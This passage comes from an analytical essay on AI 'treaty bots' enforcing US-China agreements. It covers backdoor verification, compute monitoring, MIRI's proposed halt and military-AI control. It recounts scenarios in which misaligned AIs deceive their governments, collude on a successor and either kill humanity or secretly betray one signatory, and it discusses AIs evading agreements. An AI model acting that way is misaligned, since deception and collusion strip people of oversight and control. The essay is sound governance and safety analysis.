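Developers can still reach fairly confident conclusions about their own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in every context and that it has failed to notice. Part of the argument rests on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, which supports only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also concedes that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects, and a backdoor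 is misalignment of this kind. Anthropic has complete access to its models and knows the people who trained them. A rival government would have less access and know less about those people, and if its threshold were 3.6 per cent, "somewhat unlikely" would not be good enough.

### What chips and data centres can show

Hardware is easier to check. Cottier and Bye worked from satellite images and public sources. They counted the cooling units at the Chinese site, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI computers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that some of the buildings were in use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

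Inspectors could learn much more if the owner cooperated. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a US-Chinese agreement under which each side must declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Data centres could supply usage logs. Chips might also use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing the details of the training.

Such checks could confirm that a state had declared all its large training runs, and make it harder to train a secret replacement for the treaty bot. Similar methods might one day prove that a data centre is running the exact version of the bot that both states inspected, though this goes beyond the agreement Daley describes.

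But none of this reveals the AI's goals. In the experiments on gaming tests, every training set had 970 examples and every run took the same number of steps. A log of chip use would therefore have looked practically identical for the model that gave 6.7 per cent misaligned answers and the model that gave 15.7 per cent. The results differed because of what the examples contained. Likewise, an AI that would enforce the treaty faithfully and one that would betray it could be trained in the same building, for the same number of hours on the same chips.

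Computing power is only a proxy, even for capability. Daley notes that better algorithms can get more out of a training run that stays within the limit, and that a trained model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer.

Closer monitoring also exposes secrets. To confirm the size of a training run, an inspector might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information shows how fast a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis and which sites do military work. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they have collected. The digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman imagine, which forgets everything except evidence of a crime, would do this very well. The states would then have to verify the inspector, but it could be a much simpler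 AI than the treaty bot, with no power to enforce anything.

Technical experts cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests, but instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

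A treaty bot would have to win over many people who could not inspect it. Shulman remarked that voters could make little sense of hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that non-experts might rely on chains of trust, in which each person trusts some authority that can check the AI. Those authorities would include each country's generals and intelligence agencies, and some of them would probably oppose the treaty. Daley expects opponents of any AI agreement to present every hypothetical way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Opponents of a treaty bot could always point to a possible backdoor that inspectors had not yet ruled out.

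## What do critics say could go wrong?

Most critics whose objections apply to treaty bots were writing about something else. Zack M. Davis did respond to *Propositions*, and Bostrom and Shulman list several dangers themselves. The other objections challenge assumptions that the proposal shares with many plans for advanced AI, such as that someone will be able to align it in time.

### An enforcer that betrays both sides

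AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes something very close to a treaty bot. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both secretly misaligned by 2028. Each persuades its country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. In 2029, after a huge arms build-up, the AIs propose that both countries end the arms race by replacing them with a shared successor, Consensus-1, whose stated goal is the success of both America and China. The two AIs design it together, and international monitors watch as the United States replaces its chips.

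AI 2027 describes a scenario in which American and Chinese AIs jointly design Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty, but the compromise they reach is between themselves, not their countries. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted goals of both AIs and has no rival. It waits while poverty ends and most diseases become curable, because waiting improves its chances of success, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

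Joint construction protects each state from the other, but not from the AIs that design and inspect the system if those AIs share an interest against both states. A second inspector adds little if it has the same fault as the first, as with AIs that vote on a decision. A shared fault would not be surprising in the scenario, because the Chinese company had stolen an earlier American model and trained it further.

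A later scenario from 2026, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, has a less deadly version in which one of three leading AIs is loyal to its makers. The AIs agree to divide outer space. The Chinese AI gets half, a rogue American AI gets a quarter, and the loyal AI looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. They design a Consensus-1 that publicly enforces an arms control treaty and secretly enforces this division. The loyal AI tells the White House about both agreements, but the Chinese AI tells its government only about the treaty. Consensus-1 enforces both, and the Chinese leaders learn too late that their AI betrayed them and eventually lose power. A treaty bot could therefore fully enforce a treaty while also enforcing a secret deal that harms one of the signatories.

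Neither story is an argument against treaty bots in general. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that designing an AI to follow a treaty will be easy once somebody can align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), because the method that makes it obey its developer's written specification should also make it obey a treaty. They think switching existing infrastructure to treaty-following AI would be harder, but that the parts already switched could protect the process. If one side broke the deal when 30 per cent of its infrastructure had been switched, it would have to fight that 30 per cent as well as all of its rival's infrastructure.

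*AI 2027* also puts the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, more than a year before the deal. Consensus-1 did not cause the loss of that control, though it could not restore it. Shulman himself states the premise that this objection targets. He told Patel that AI cannot help rivals trust each other once hostile AI has subverted everything.

### Agents that look for a way round

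Even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can wreck an agreement. Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI and law, argues that such an AI would by default have incentives to break the law. This makes it hard for anyone to promise today how they will behave once they have advanced AI.

O'Keefe gives the example of two AI companies that consider sharing their future profits and adopting common safety measures, so that neither has to race. One company worries that the other's AI will try to enrich only the other's shareholders. That AI could create a second AI that secretly earns money and pays the shareholders directly, bypassing the company so that the partner cannot claim its share. It might also corrupt the courts. The first company therefore refuses the deal. O'Keefe points out that states face a similar problem. He compares promises about military AI to the security assurances that Ukraine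 received for giving up its nuclear weapons. Russia later violated those assurances.

O'Keefe's remedy is for both parties to build law-following AI and let each other inspect it. A commenter asked why the inspectors would not just check whether the AI intended to harm the other party. Another suspected that leaders who need inspections to keep them honest would interfere with the inspections.

A treaty bot might solve part of the problem O'Keefe describes, because it could enforce a deal without courts, though he was not writing about such bots. But two states that agree to build one in five years' time are making the kind of promise he distrusts. Each state's own AIs would have five years to find ways round that promise, and they could also look for ways round the finished bot, perhaps by arranging a forbidden training run through a company in a third country.

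### Which comes first, the treaty or the bot?

States may need a treaty to gain time for alignment research, but they cannot safely build a treaty bot until that research has succeeded. They could avoid this problem by starting with an agreement that people can enforce.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a strict agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the agreement, because a US pause alone might gain only about six months.

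The agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary*, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve these runs on site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility.

The limits are consistent with each other. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and about four years to reach the prohibited one. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s and could reach the prohibited threshold in about half an hour. Inspectors therefore have to watch large sites continuously.

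Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets. The signatories would also have to relax its ban before they could build a treaty bot. The agreement is meant to halt AI development before AI can automate AI research, and Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would need at least human-level abilities.

*AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, which would leave more room. Under this plan, the United States and China agree to avoid an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo listed the plan's four principles: governments gain time, AI developers publish their research, other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, and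 progress stays reversible. For example, if the deal collapses, the data centres built after it are destroyed so that the parties can't resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before.

Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the others. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and checking equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. Kokotajlo expects hundreds of officials on both sides to be in constant contact, much as American and Soviet officials were in the Second World War, when the two countries cooperated closely without trusting each other.

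In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI that can do everything the best human experts can, but faster and more cheaply. These systems then help with alignment research, and the pause can continue as long as the problem remains unsolved. Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will take years because a misaligned AI could hide its faults until it no longer needed to, and because each new way of building AI could force researchers to start again. He doubts a decade would be enough for humans working alone.

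AI of that level might be capable enough for a treaty bot, and open research would make one easier to inspect. So Plan A could come first and a treaty bot later. The 2026 scenario follows a similar order. The treaty begins by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, which makes training impossible. Consensus-1 starts work only months later, when factories have produced the first chips that can run nothing else.

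Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does. Those estimates imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

States also have little reason to take the risk of building a treaty bot if human inspection works well, and they may not have time to build one if inspection is failing. The best opportunity would be an agreement that is holding but very burdensome, like the shutdown in the scenario. Bostrom and Shulman never say that a treaty bot should come first, so the timing objection limits when their idea could help but doesn't refute it.

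### Is the text too human?

Davis finds *Propositions* too conservative and too anthropomorphic. To him it reads as though Bostrom and Shulman were updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world in which its basic concepts no longer apply. He imagines a political campaign that trains AIs to argue for its candidate online, and they keep arguing after the candidate loses. Davis thinks it is a mistake to ask whether these AIs have a right to free speech. Being unable to post might be as bad for them as being unable to breathe is for a person. He thinks the real problem is that their makers gave them goals that nobody wants them to pursue any more.

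Davis also thinks Bostrom and Shulman use "aligned" in too weak a sense. They suggest that successfully aligned AIs may be due compensation, but he argues that an AI that fully shared its makers' goals would have no separate goals to spend it on. People compensate each other because they want different things. Davis suspects that this habit evolved among creatures of roughly equal power, and notes that humans have rarely extended it to weaker animals.

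His examples concern the interests of AIs, so the critique applies to treaty bots only indirectly. In one respect it does not apply to them, because their designers choose their motives and do not assume they will behave like human officials. But a bot stronger than both states would not need their goodwill, so it would have to be aligned in the strict sense Davis prefers. It may also be too conservative to assume that the parties to an important treaty will still be states after an intelligence explosion.

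Davis is more interested in a bargain between people and AIs. He argues that getting 0.01 per cent of the resources humanity might one day reach would be a wonderful deal for people, and that an AI with alien goals could easily spare it. But nobody knows how to make such a deal and be sure it will hold. In Bostrom and Shulman's second procedure, people design the enforcer and the AI inspects it. This would help only if people could design something capable of restraining that AI.

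A reply in the comments on behalf of both authors explained that the text was the outline of a book they had abandoned after getting stuck. They decided to publish what they had, without tailoring it to any audience. They wanted ideas that might be useful across a wide range of futures. They conceded that analogies probably work poorly in this area, but suggested that reasoning from first principles could be just as prone to error. The abandoned book helps explain why treaty bots get only a few lines, but the reply doesn't supply the missing argument.

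### A bargain that nobody can undo

Even a perfectly loyal enforcer could enforce a bad treaty. The terms might be unjust from the start, fail to say what the negotiators meant, or become outdated. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a change that makes the terms badly wrong, the chance that this has happened is 18 per cent after ten years, 64 per cent after fifty and 87 per cent after a century. If AI makes the world change faster, that chance will rise more quickly.

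This objection applies directly to Bostrom and Shulman's text, which refers to "permanent treaties". But they share the concern and warn against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. But people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from taking over later. The paper therefore considers it plausibly good to build institutions that resist changes unless they are endorsed, although this might require much the same methods as locking in a particular creed.

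MIRI's agreement requires a review every three years, and amendments need consensus on an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Neither country can rewrite the rules alone, but the one with the better deal can block any correction. For example, a state that gets 9 of a treaty's 10 points of benefit has no reason to accept an even split. Citizens and other countries might have no vote.

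An expiry date would change this, because the favoured state would lose its 9 points unless it agreed to a renewal. But a known end date gives both sides a reason to prepare for a race as it approaches, just as tit for tat stops working when there is no next round. MIRI's agreement lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time, the other members can take steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and it must cooperate with them. A treaty bot could enforce these terms, which would make a temporary treaty safer. But they would also make leaving less attractive, and a state in a bad bargain might feel trapped.

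### Helping the wrong people keep their promises

The public sometimes benefits when parties can't bind themselves to an agreement. Suppose two companies secretly agree to keep prices high. Each earns 10 points if both keep the agreement and 5 if they compete honestly. If only one undercuts the other, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. Both are tempted to cheat, so the cartel tends to collapse and customers benefit. An AI that could stop either company from lowering its prices would keep the cartel together.

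Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination technology could help criminal conspiracies, such as those for price-fixing or terrorism. They also say despots could become harder to overthrow and have less need to satisfy the public or the wider elite. Peace between countries could suffer if governments could reliably prevent their people from revolting against a war. Political factions might bind their members more tightly, at the expense of neutral institutions.

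They mainly counter that coordination at a higher level can suppress coordination at a lower level. For example, a government with better enforcement could break up cartels, although cartels might first become strong enough to block the regulation. This argument is weaker against the worry about despots, since a despot already controls the government.

If enforcement bots are easier to set up within one country than between rivals, a dictator could use them to guarantee obedience at home well before any two hostile states could use them to guarantee peace.

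### Who gives the order?

A treaty bot that can stop a breach by force needs some power over its members' armed forces. In November 2026, the US government described an understanding with China that weighs against giving AI such power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In December, Catherine Thorbecke reported China's own account, which was that the two countries should always keep AI under human control.

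China and the US reached an understanding in 2024 that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither step gives an AI any authority over a government.

The Shenzhen understanding would still allow a bot that only inspects and reports, and it might allow one that cuts the power to a data centre. But it appears to rule out one that decides for itself to attack a secret training site.

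Adding human approval would not easily fix this. If both governments have to approve each action, the one that cheated will refuse. If either can approve alone, each can use the bot as a weapon against the other, limited only by the bot's own judgement of whether there was a breach. MIRI's agreement has a similar problem, since its council acts by unanimous consensus and an accused member could presumably block a finding against itself. The agreement also permits states to respond on their own, with sanctions or, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military operations. That keeps people in charge but again depends on retaliation.

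A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected more broadly that it was an illusion to think humans would remain in charge of a system like Consensus-1, even if they had designed the treaty it enforced.

Bostrom and Shulman write that autonomous AI forces should exist only under the joint supervision and control of several groups in society, so that nobody can use them for a coup. They do not explain how this would work when the groups belong to states that are hostile to each other.

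Governments might also change their minds under pressure. In *AI 2027*, American commanders dislike taking humans out of military decisions, but they do it anyway because they fear falling behind China. States willing to give their own AI that much power to win a race might also give a shared AI some power if doing so would end the race.

Promises to keep humans in control of military AI also face a commitment problem. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. A weapon that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval. Each state would need a way to check the other's weapons without learning their secrets, and something like Bostrom and Shulman's forgetful inspector could do this. Governments might find a treaty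 bot easiest to accept if it has no weapons of its own.
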